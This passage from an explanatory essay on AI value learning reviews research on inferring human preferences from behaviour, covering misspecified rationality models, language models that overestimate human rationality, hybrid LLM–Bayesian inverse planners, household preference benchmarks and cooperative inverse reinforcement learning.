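To see why, suppose a reward function contains a loan, meaning a bonus of 99 today and a penalty of 100 tomorrow. Someone who gives tomorrow's rewards a weight of 0.99 is indifferent to the loan, so an observer who assumes that weight can add it to the person's reward function without changing any prediction. If the person's true weight is 0.98, the penalty counts for only 98 today and the loan is worth taking. A machine maximizing the reward function at the true weight would go out of its way to take the loan, and if the loan were a million times larger, it would outweigh everything else the person wanted. Errors about probabilities work the same way, because a huge bet that is fair at the assumed odds is very attractive or very bad at slightly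 different ones.

One case is enough to rule out a guarantee, even though few people's tastes contain enormous hidden loans. Skalse and Abate recognise this and say that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, though a programmer would have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true reward function. People's prior assumptions about what people want are one source of such restrictions. Whether the result about discount rates extends to hyperbolic discounting, which is closer to how people behave, was also an open question in 2024.

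They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can completely reverse the inferred rewards. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee and someone who very slightly prefers coffee both choose almost at random, so a small error in the observed frequencies can make one look like the other. The mistake would do little harm in this case, because neither person would mind much about getting the other drink. It would matter more if a machine ignored how weak the preference was and, for example, bought a year's supply of the wrong drink.

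### When better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a bad case. Suppose someone can choose any point on a slider from 0 to 1, and the only record of their behaviour is that they chose 1. An ordinary observer infers that they like high numbers. But they might like low numbers and have a compulsion to pick values in a very narrow band around 1. If the band is narrow enough, their overall behaviour is almost identical to what the observer's model predicts for someone who likes low numbers, yet the observer has inferred the opposite of their true preference.

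Hong and colleagues proved that when people choose from a continuous range, one can construct a bias like this for any set of observations. They think such a bias is unlikely in practice because it has to affect exactly the choices that the observer happened to record.

Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for an option must never make a person go back to preferring the alternative. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better doesn't send them back to vanilla. There must also be a single reward function that fits the data best. Then the expected error in the inferred rewards is at most

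$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{(error in the model of the person)}$$

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. The model's error is the average gap between its predictions and the person's actual choices, given what the person really wants. A better model therefore gives a tighter limit on the error about rewards.

This result doesn't contradict the example of Rosa, where the observer's error is numerically small but has a large effect on predictions. Given her true dislike of practising, a model with a γ of 0.98 would predict practice on 42 per cent of evenings instead of 88, which is a large error by the measure that Hong and colleagues use. But nobody could calculate that error without already knowing how Rosa feels about practising. The observer can only check predictions made with the inferred rewards, and those predictions are perfect.

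Hong and colleagues also tested their result with ten volunteers who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play, then inferred the pad's position using a series of models of the players, from one that assumed near-perfect play to one that matched the imitation. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the models improved. This is encouraging evidence from real human errors, but the machine had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew the answer because they had placed the pad.

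Skalse and Abate object to the assumptions behind the positive result. Several reward functions usually fit a person's behaviour equally well. Hong and colleagues left open how often log-concavity holds, and they measured error by the numerical distance between rewards, so two opposite reward functions count as close if both are small. These objections weaken the general guarantee more than they weaken the experiments, where the researchers could see whether the inferred pad was in the right place.

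Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had already studied typical cases rather than worst cases. They simulated people who departed from perfect rationality in one of eight ways, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small, randomly generated decision problems, seven of the eight biases could reveal more about a person's rewards than perfect rationality did, but only at some strengths of the bias, with enough data, and when the observer knew exactly which bias the person had.

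In their driving simulation, for example, a driver who plans far ahead merges the same way however much she values speed. A short-sighted driver leaves the road to overtake if she values speed highly, but merges normally if she values it less. Out of four possible preferences, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of about 0.5 after watching the most short-sighted driver, but still only about 0.25, no better than a guess, after watching the most far-sighted one.

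If the observer instead took a biased person for a noisily rational one, the inference could be worse than if the observer had ignored the person's behaviour and kept the prior. But a rough model of the bias was often enough. Observers usually did much better than those who assumed noisy rationality if they knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or even if they mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are averages over simulated problems, so an observer can still assume the right kind of bias and get the preference backwards, as in Rosa's case.

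### Observers trained on behaviour

Other researchers have trained neural networks to interpret behaviour without giving them a planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) built the best-known early example, ToMnet, which learned to predict what simulated agents would do next from examples of their past behaviour. This was the network that Jara-Ettinger compared with an infant. ToMnet forms an internal summary of each agent, which may contain something like the agent's beliefs and desires, but nobody can identify which part represents either.

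In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) reintroduce some structure by having a network estimate preferences and beliefs separately. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, in six categories such as food and classes. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. The network estimates preferences from ten of a pedestrian's other walks. To estimate beliefs, it compares those ten walks with five recent ones, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has shut. It then has to predict the destination from these two estimates and the current path.

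The network learned from 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians. Halfway through a walk, it predicted the right destination 36 per cent of the time for both familiar and new pedestrians. A hand-built inverse planner, which used the pedestrian's past destinations and a good model of how pedestrians move, scored 35 per cent for familiar pedestrians and 40 per cent for new ones. By the end of the walk, the inverse planner scored 93 per cent for familiar pedestrians and the network scored 56 per cent. When pedestrians held combinations of false beliefs that were absent from the network's training data, the network scored 52 per cent at the end of the walk. A similar network that could bypass the estimates of beliefs and preferences scored 44 per cent, so making predictions depend on those estimates seems to help with unfamiliar cases.

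Because the estimates are separate, a researcher can also change one and see how the prediction changes. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preference for classes with one for food led the network to predict a food stop. Changing the estimated beliefs so that the pedestrian thought a place was closed lowered the predicted chance of the pedestrian going there by only about two percentage points. In a stricter test, Doering and colleagues made the same change to the simulated pedestrian and checked the network's prediction against where the pedestrian then went. The network's top prediction was correct between 6 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the conditions.

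The simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs for training. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal them, and they point out that real records of people's movements contain no such labels. They suggest using indirect evidence, such as routes that change only after a transport company announces a disruption. The simulated pedestrians were also designed to be approximately rational, so they took nearly the shortest path to wherever they wanted to go. The network therefore learned many details of human-like inference from data, but people had chosen its categories and defined what counted as a belief.

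Training the network to predict destinations did little to reward accurate beliefs. Its score for detecting false beliefs (100 is perfect) peaked at 40 early in training, then fell to 33 while its destination predictions kept improving. When the researchers removed beliefs from the network, its accuracy on destinations changed by less than one percentage point.

### Predicting a choice and judging it

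Models of human choice have also become much larger. Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. Dubey and colleagues cite this work as a sign that large behavioural datasets are making models of people increasingly accurate.

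A value learner could use such a model to reduce the systematic errors in predicting people that Steinhardt and Evans warned about. But the model predicts only how likely a choice is, not whether it is a mistake. Suppose it correctly predicts that a new employee will put 3 per cent of her salary into a pension if the form already has 3 per cent printed on it, and 10 per cent if the form has 10 per cent printed on it. At least one of these choices presumably departs from what she wants, but the model could predict her choice correctly every time without containing any information about which one.

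Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls of the grid and tested how well each combination of planner and rewards predicted a person's moves. For a person who planned perfectly, the most accurate method was joint training without the assumption that people are nearly optimal. It predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, but the rewards it inferred recovered only 3 per cent of the available reward. The exact calculation recovered 98 per cent but predicted only 26 per cent of moves. The 26 per cent figure is partly misleading, because several moves are often equally good and a program can easily predict the wrong one. Even so, a programmer who chose the method with the best predictions would have chosen nearly the worst one for learning values. The order was the same for the impatient, short-sighted and overconfident people.

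More data about people doesn't remove the difficulty unless it includes what they wanted, which somebody has to find out. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly for this reason. They could have asked volunteers for examples of their behaviour and the rewards behind it, but if the researchers misunderstood the biases in those reports, they would have been wrong about what the volunteers wanted, with no way to notice.

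A supporter of learned models could reply that a good enough model can predict what people would choose in better conditions. A programmer could use it to predict how much the employee would save if she had a blank form, a week to think and a clear explanation of what each figure would mean for her retirement, and treat that prediction as what she wants. This proposal is sensible and requires much less from human observers than a complete theory of mind does. They would only have to say which conditions help people choose well, and most would agree that a week to think is better than a minute.

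They might agree less about the rest. The explanation could show the employee her likely income at 70 or the holidays she would give up in her thirties. The model might correctly predict that she would save 12 per cent after seeing the income and 5 per cent after seeing the holidays. It could also predict what she would choose after seeing both, in either order.

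## Language models that infer preferences as people do

A model fitted to records of people's choices learns how people choose. Language models such as GPT and Claude learn mostly from what people write, and later from people's ratings of their answers. Much of that writing is about why somebody did something. A language model could therefore easily learn the observer's model, which people use to interpret each other, but get a poor idea of how people really behave.

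Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that language models infer preferences roughly as people do. They asked five language models from 2024 to predict people's choices and to infer people's preferences from past choices.

### Predicting a gamble

Suppose one gambling machine always pays $5, and another pays $11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher expected value (average payoff over many plays), at $5.50, but many people would still take the certain $5.

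Liu and colleagues took 9,831 problems of this kind from choices13k, a collection of real gambling decisions with at least 15 participants per problem. They described each pair of machines to a language model and asked which one a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's choices. Judging by the error rates reported with these figures, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the machine with the higher expected value about 97 per cent of the time, but they did so about 74 per cent of the time.

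| Model, reasoning step by step | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People tend to depart from expected value by taking long shots at big prizes and avoiding risk when the chance of winning is moderate or high. GPT-4o's predictions left out most of this pattern. It still predicted people's choices better when it reasoned first than when it had to answer at once, which gave a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4-Turbo's quick answers suggest that it sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether, which is a less accurate way to predict people's choices than assuming they maximize expected value.

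The design of the test probably exaggerates the problem. According to the prompt, the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and anyone who takes that literally will name the machine with the higher expected value. The models also had to name a single machine. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and thinks 60 per cent of people will take machine A should still answer "A" every time. When Liu and colleagues asked for percentages instead, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.85 and its squared error fell by about a fifth. But its correlation with people's choices did not improve, so the question's wording can't be the whole explanation.

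One appendix table gives 0.54 instead of 0.94, apparently for the same test. This looks like a copying error, because 0.54 also appears in a table about a different comparison. Predictions for men and women of various ages gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what a monkey would choose, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had actually done.

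Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people also overestimated how closely others follow expected value. GPT-4o's error therefore goes in the same direction as a human observer's. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to make the same predictions, however, so nobody knows whether the two errors are the same size.

### Sweets and electric shocks

The preference task comes from Jern and colleagues, whose participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked item X. The items were sweets for 43 participants and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the other 42, who instead judged how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

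A simplified version of their calculation shows how the two differ. Suppose a sweet is either nice (utility 1) or delicious (utility 2), with a 0.4 chance of being delicious, and a shock is either mild (utility −1) or severe (utility −2), with a 0.6 chance of being mild. People choose by the softmax rule with β = 1.

| What the person took | Chance that sweet X is delicious | Chance that shock X is mild |
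|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed yet | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| X and A together, leaving B | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| X, leaving A | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| X, leaving A and B | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Taking two sweets instead of one is weak evidence about either of them. Accepting two shocks when one was available is so odd that it suggests both are probably mild. The double choice is therefore the least informative of these three for sweets but the most informative for shocks. The order for shocks depends on the exact question. If the observer asks how likely it is that no other shock is milder than X, the answer is 0.81 for the last row and 0.79 for the double shock.

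GPT-4-Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare them two at a time, which takes 1,081 comparisons. They shuffled the colours of the sweets and the order of everything else, so that a model would gain little if the original study was in its training data.

| Rankings compared | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answering at once, and people | 0.65 | 0.51 |
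| GPT-4o reasoning step by step, and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step, and the Bayesian model | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| People, and the Bayesian model | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A typical participant's ranking correlated with the group's average at 0.90 for sweets and 0.76 for shocks. GPT-4o was closer to the group's average than most participants were, although pooling many runs of a model evens out its random errors.

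When the choices involved shocks, GPT-4o agreed with people more than with the Bayesian model, so it may share some of people's shortcuts. Jern and colleagues found that a rule using one feature of a choice, such as how many shocks the person accepted, fitted 21 of 39 participants better than their Bayesian model did.

### What agreement with people establishes

GPT-4o mispredicted people's choices but interpreted choices much as people do. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share the human assumption that other people act rationally.

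The ranking task doesn't support all of that. The choosers were hypothetical and had no real preferences among sweets, so the 0.97, like the scores in the food-truck study, measures only agreement with human observers.

The task also doesn't reveal how rational GPT-4o assumes people are. According to Jern and colleagues, a model in which the chooser never slips gives nearly the same rankings as one in which she sometimes does, so they needed another experiment to tell the two apart. If Rachel always takes the best option, seeing her choose sweet X over sweet A several times is no more informative than seeing it once. Thirty participants judged the repeated choices to be better evidence, so they must have expected some slips. People seem to assume noisy rationality, a milder assumption than GPT-4o apparently made about gamblers.

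None of the 47 choices between bags of sweets contains any sign of a mistake, either. Evans and colleagues found that people do consider temptation and false beliefs when a walker takes an odd route to lunch, and most participants in the notched mazes realised that a walker had missed an opening. These findings are consistent with the results from the 47 choices if people treat a choice as a sign of what the chooser wants until something in the situation, such as a detour past a nearer donut shop, suggests otherwise.

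For a value learner, knowing when choices don't reflect preferences matters more than the default assumption that they do. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning already makes that assumption, so it mistakes every oversight for a preference. GPT-4o's near-perfect score on sweets is no evidence that language models have learned when to drop the assumption.

The score did not carry over even to the food trucks. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the animations of the hungry student. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.15 with people's ratings of his desires and at −0.03 with their ratings of his beliefs. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 reached 0.45 and 0.52. Some of this failure comes from misreading the pictures, and the sweets task did not require models to read pictures.

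### Two kinds of alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Liu and colleagues propose dividing it into alignment with human expectations and alignment with human behaviour, and training separate models for each. A model aligned with expectations should drop human habits such as settling for a worse answer to save effort, while a model that stands in for people in a simulated survey or experiment should keep them.

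This advice is sensible for building a good assistant or a realistic simulation, but it helps less with value learning. Suppose Priya pays $60 to insure a $500 phone against a 5 per cent risk of losing it. The expected loss is $25. A program built on the assumption that she is maximising her money must infer that she puts the risk above 12 per cent, or that the phone is worth more than $1,200 to her. It might then keep warning her not to leave the phone on café tables. A program with a good model of behaviour accounts for people's tendency to overpay to avoid small risks, so it infers very little about the phone from her purchase.

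The second program is better, but it still can't determine whether Priya made a mistake or reasonably bought some peace of mind. It may also need the observer's model in order to talk to her, since she would probably explain the purchase by giving her reasons and be puzzled by an account of how people weigh probabilities. So an assistant that learned her values would need both models and an assumption about which of her purchases to count as mistakes.

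"Human expectations" also covers both how people expect others to behave and what they think an assistant should do for them, and these can differ. Someone's preference for a careful, consistent answer from a chatbot doesn't show that she believes her neighbours are careful and consistent.

### Do newer models overrate people?

Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and apparently nobody has repeated their two tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer evidence about whether models overestimate people comes mainly from a guessing game called the beauty contest.

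Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess 33. If everyone else worked that out, the best guess would be 22, and so on down to 0, which perfectly rational players would pick. To win against real people, a player has to judge how many steps of this reasoning the others will take.

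In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 play the game against groups of people described in the prompt, then compared the models' numbers with those that such groups had chosen in earlier experiments. Except for a small Llama model, the models usually chose lower numbers than people did. The winning number is also lower than the average, so low choices alone don't show that the models overrated their opponents. The table also gives the approximate winning number for four of the games.

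| Opponents, and the fraction | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

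All three models guessed too low against the conference audience, as if game theorists played almost perfectly. Against the first-year students, GPT-4o and Claude guessed too high. GPT-4o's guess of 23.7 would have been right if the students had averaged about 36, so it underestimated their sophistication. But the prompt described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so its guess may partly reflect role-playing as a student.

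HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* summarises the later journal version of this study and reports that models tend to lose by playing "too smart", because they expect people to reason more logically than people do. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the published version includes newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The 2024 figures support the headline claim for only some opponents. The models appear to exaggerate the gap between experts and beginners at least as much as they overrate people in general.

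Alekseenko and colleagues found that most models adjusted their guesses to the opponents in the prompt. By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the larger models in a series reasoned more steps ahead, but that no model in the series adapted its depth of reasoning to the other players. Such a model would assume that a child and a chess champion reason equally far ahead, and its errors about people would depend more on its own size than on the people themselves.

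Other recent work studies models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless prompted to do otherwise. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview of such experiments, describes behaviour ranging from human-like biases to economic rationality. These findings would matter for value learning if models predict people's choices by working out what they would choose themselves. GPT-4o's results are consistent with that. When Liu and colleagues asked it to choose between the gambling machines as a participant, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as its predictions about other people. This pattern could arise if GPT-4o projects its own choices onto others, as people project their tastes onto strangers, or if it calculates expected value whenever it sees a gamble.

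### Hypotheses from a language model, weights from Bayes' rule

A hand-built inverse planner considers only the explanations its programmer thought of. A language model can generate many more, but it often weighs them badly, so several research groups have divided the work between the two.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* describes a system called LAIP. A language model lists possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. LAIP then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates with a few lines of ordinary arithmetic.

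One test resembles the food-truck study. A simulated diner can see an open Chinese restaurant but walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view. It is closed, so the diner goes back and eats Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. This ranking was one of 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5 per cent.

| Method, all using GPT-4o | Probability given to the natural conclusion |
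|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o answering at once | 1.2% |

GPT-4o's immediate answer was less accurate than if it had ignored the diner completely. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the diner preferred Chinese food, as the walk ended at the Chinese restaurant. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner took the same path, LAIP correctly reduced the probability of the first explanation to 0.3 per cent.

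The researchers also tested LAIP on 300 questions about people searching for things in a flat. With GPT-4 as its language model, it chose the right goal 68 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74 per cent for people. But when the person in the flat had a false belief, LAIP was right only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for people. Adding Bayes' rule evidently doesn't help much if the language model wrongly predicts what someone with a false belief would do.

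In a more open-ended test, LAIP had to infer an office worker's favourite foods from four meals. She ate something plain three times, because she was ill or nothing else was available, and chose Thai food the fourth time. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37 per cent to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o on its own gave them 5 per cent and gave 62 per cent to a taste for plain or comforting food. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake as the readers at Duke who treated an assigned essay as its writer's opinion. LAIP largely avoids this mistake by estimating, for each hypothesis about her preferences, what she would have eaten in that situation.

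The language model still determines which explanations are considered. The researchers warn that its suggestions may be biased or stereotyped, and that these biases and stereotypes could then become entrenched. If every explanation it suggests for Joseph, the manager who hired his cousin, is some form of corruption, even a careful calculation can only show which form fits best.

Ying and colleagues take the division further with LIRAS, in which a language model reads the instructions and pictures and writes a small program describing the situation, what the agent can see and what it might want. A Bayesian planner then infers the agent's desires and beliefs. On all 78 original food-truck scenarios, the correlation between its inferences and people's ratings was 0.75 for desires and 0.80 for beliefs, compared with 0.23 and 0.01 for the language model alone. The model that Baker and colleagues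 built by hand for that experiment did better on desires and about as well on beliefs, but they tested it on only the 73 scenarios they kept.

The researchers also ran a version in which the language model wrote the same program but then made the inferences itself. The correlations dropped to 0.19 and 0.03, so the language model's main weakness was weighing explanations, even when it had a clear description of the scene.

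OpenAI's o3, with no planner attached, did about as well as LIRAS on most of a set of puzzles about keys and locked doors, but it fell behind when the rules allowed one key to open several doors. Ying and colleagues also tried AutoToM, a system that automates both Bayesian inverse planning and the search for a suitable model of the agent. AutoToM accepts only text, so other models described the animations for it, and their descriptions were too inaccurate to reason from.

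These hybrids deliberately copy the structure of human inference, and they assume the agent is approximately rational. A programmer could replace that assumption with a better model of behaviour, which would be difficult inside GPT-4o. But the improved system might score worse on tests like LIRAS's, which measure agreement with human judges.

### Habits that nobody mentions

Some tests do have true answers. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 290 preferences that a household robot might have to infer. An instruction such as "prepare an apple" doesn't specify whether to wash or cut it, or where to put it. The robot receives three recordings of a simulated user's earlier actions and must identify the preference that applies to a new instruction in a new room.

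The latest version of the study includes models from 2026. Its main tests use 215 of the preferences. Some are about how to store and handle things, such as whether eggs go in the fridge or the pantry, and the rest are about what order to do chores in. To find out how much the recordings helped, the researchers also ran the tests without them.

| Model and type of recording | Storage and handling, without → with recordings | Order of chores, without → with recordings |
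|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written logs | 82% → 92% | 19% → 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, written logs | 82% → 90% | 18% → 77% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, written logs | 84% → 91% | 19% → 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 32% → 63% | 14% → 52% |

The models that read written logs could guess most storage preferences before seeing anything the user had done, because they already had a good prior about where people keep things. Without recordings, they could barely predict the order in which someone would do the chores, but three recordings improved those predictions enormously. These results are much better than the older models' answers about the diner would suggest, and the language models achieved them without a separate Bayesian planner.

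Gemini did worse, apparently because it had to extract the preference from video. Its accuracy on the order of chores also fell more when the test moved to a different room from the recordings, from 68 to 52 per cent, compared with a fall from 87 to 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models watching video partly learned features of the room rather than the preference.

They then had the models plan the chore, and counted how many steps someone would have to add, remove or change to get the correct plan. For storage and handling, where a correct plan had about 16 steps, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 corrections when it worked straight from the recordings, 2.4 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.1 when it was given the true preference. GPT-5.5 could therefore act on these preferences almost perfectly once it knew them, and nearly all of its errors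 came from inferring them. Writing the preference down also lets the user read and correct it.

These users are easier to learn from than real ones, because the recordings were made to illustrate preferences and nobody in them gives in to temptation or forgets to put the eggs away. A program that watched three recordings of Nora at the office drinks machine would write "prefers coffee at work", and the benchmark cannot mark that wrong. The averages also favour people with ordinary habits. A model that scores 82 per cent without any evidence is relying on what most people do, but someone who keeps eggs in the pantry needs it to detect that she differs.

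### A template that nobody chose

GPT-4o ranks choices of sweets as people do, though nobody programmed it to. If ordinary training produces the human way of inferring preferences, developers have adopted it without deciding to or considering which of its errors to leave out.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this might happen because books, articles and blog posts are edited to remove mistakes and bad reasoning, so a model that learns from them may overestimate how well people reason. They also hypothesise that, in later stages of training, imitating good written answers may push a model towards human behaviour, since it copies what a writer did, while ratings may push it towards human expectations, since a rater rewards what looks right. They did not test this hypothesis. It isn't obvious that the claim about imitation is correct, because a carefully written answer isn't typical human behaviour.

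Language models may also match people simply because they reason well. The Bayesian model and the average participant agree at 0.98 about sweets, so anything that reasons well about the problem will agree with people too. Developers train language models to get mathematics and logic right, and the models came close to human rankings only when they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o might have reached the human answer about sweets without learning anything specific about how humans judge each other.

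The electric shock results are better evidence that the language models picked up something specifically human, because people and the Bayesian model disagree more there and GPT-4o's answers were closer to people's. The same was true of all five language models when they reasoned step by step, including the smallest, whose answers had a correlation of 0.53 with people's and at most 0.40 with those of the two main versions of the Bayesian model. Text about pain and reluctance may have taught the language models how people think about unpleasant choices. They might also have found the same shortcuts independently, since counting the shocks is an obvious one.

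Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the shock task to one model at three stages: after training on text alone, after training to imitate written answers, and after training on ratings. If agreement with people rose at the last stage while agreement with the Bayesian model did not, the increase would probably come from the raters. Repeating the experiment with assigned essays would show whether models also learn to make the errors that the readers at Duke made.

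A language model need not keep the human template. Fine-tuning on records of real choices, as with Centaur, can teach a model to predict how people actually behave, and just replacing "person" with "monkey" in the prompt moved GPT-4o's predictions closer to human behaviour. But a developer must first know that the model needs correcting, and comparing its interpretations with those of human judges would not reveal the problem, because GPT-4o scored 0.97 on that test.

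## Robots and assistants that people try to teach

People often behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes works more slowly and makes larger loops than he needs to, because he is thinking about what she will notice. Supporters of human-like inference can therefore also argue that if people adjust their behaviour for an observer who will understand it as another person would, a machine that interprets it differently will miss part of what they are trying to tell it.

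### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. If its owner wants coffee, the robot therefore tries to get it for her instead of learning to seek coffee for itself.

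The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, a woman makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

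A person who does a task as well as possible may give a robot a poor demonstration. In simulations, an expert walked straight to the most valuable place on a map and stayed there, which revealed little about the rest of the map. A teacher also visited other valuable places, and the robot made better choices afterwards.

### One round in the kitchen

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, add a psychological model of the human player. She follows the softmax rule, but the value of an action now includes its effect on what the robot believes. Leaving out the state of the kitchen and the robot's own move, the two central equations are

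$$P(a \mid \theta, b) \propto e^{\beta Q(a,\,b,\,\theta)} \qquad\qquad b'(\theta) \propto P(a \mid \theta, b)\; b(\theta)$$

Here θ is her goal, *b* is the robot's belief about it, *b′* is its belief after seeing her action *a*, and *Q* is how well the pair can expect to do from then on. The equations are circular, because *Q* depends on how the robot will interpret *a*, and the right interpretation depends on *Q*. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last turn, and at each turn they look for a way for her to act and a way for the robot to interpret her action that are consistent with each other.

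In a simplified round, Lena wants soup, but her kitchen robot initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to salad and 0.4 to soup. The right meal is worth 4 to her and the wrong one 0. She can chop some spinach, which only the salad needs, or wait. The effort of chopping takes 1 off the value she gets, while the robot could chop the spinach without reducing that value. Any unneeded spinach goes in the fridge. β is 1.

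A robot that interprets her literally assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal. If it did, she would get the right meal whatever she did, and waiting would save her the chore. She would wait with probability 0.73 whether she wanted soup or salad, so the robot learns nothing about her goal when she waits.

A robot that expects a person to teach it assumes she knows it is unsure what she wants. Suppose the robot will make soup if she waits and salad if she chops. If she wants salad, she gets a reward of 3 by chopping and 0 by waiting, so she waits with probability 0.05. If she wants soup, she gets 4 by waiting and −1 by chopping, so she nearly always waits.

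| How the robot interprets Lena | Chance she waits if she wants soup | Chance she waits if she wants salad | Probability of soup after she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literally | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| As teaching | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

Waiting now means soup, because someone who wanted salad would have done something about it.

But the arithmetic would work equally well if chopping spinach meant soup and waiting meant salad. Fisac and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button could mean the red object, as long as the person and the robot both expected it to. People usually settle on the obvious convention without discussing it. This may be the best reason to give a machine human-like assumptions, since a robot with a different sense of what is obvious could reason flawlessly and still bring the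 wrong object.

Players could instead learn a convention from experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for doing this when a human and an assistant start without a common language and play repeatedly. This approach would suit a household robot better than a robot that has to understand a stranger the first time.

### The cooking experiment

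Fisac and colleagues tested their method in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the person can't finish the meal alone. The researchers assume that she can't or won't say what she is making. In one scenario, she wants soup and the robot expects salad. She waits when a person who wanted salad would have added spinach. The literal robot learns nothing from this, while the other robot infers that she wants soup and helps her make it.

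They then added two more recipes and measured how often the pair made the right one.

| How reliably the person chooses | Ordinary IRL | Teaching and interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large unless the cook acts very erratically. However, the cook was simulated and reasoned exactly as the robot assumed. The table therefore shows how much two players gain if they understand each other, but not whether a real cook and a robot would understand each other.

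Later work has made such games easier to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues cut the computation by an exponential factor, and the simulated humans still taught in larger problems. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which a single action can be enough to reveal the goal if both players reason about teaching. The standard method can infer only a limited amount in the same games. They demonstrate this with a simple block-building task.

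### When the person is not teaching

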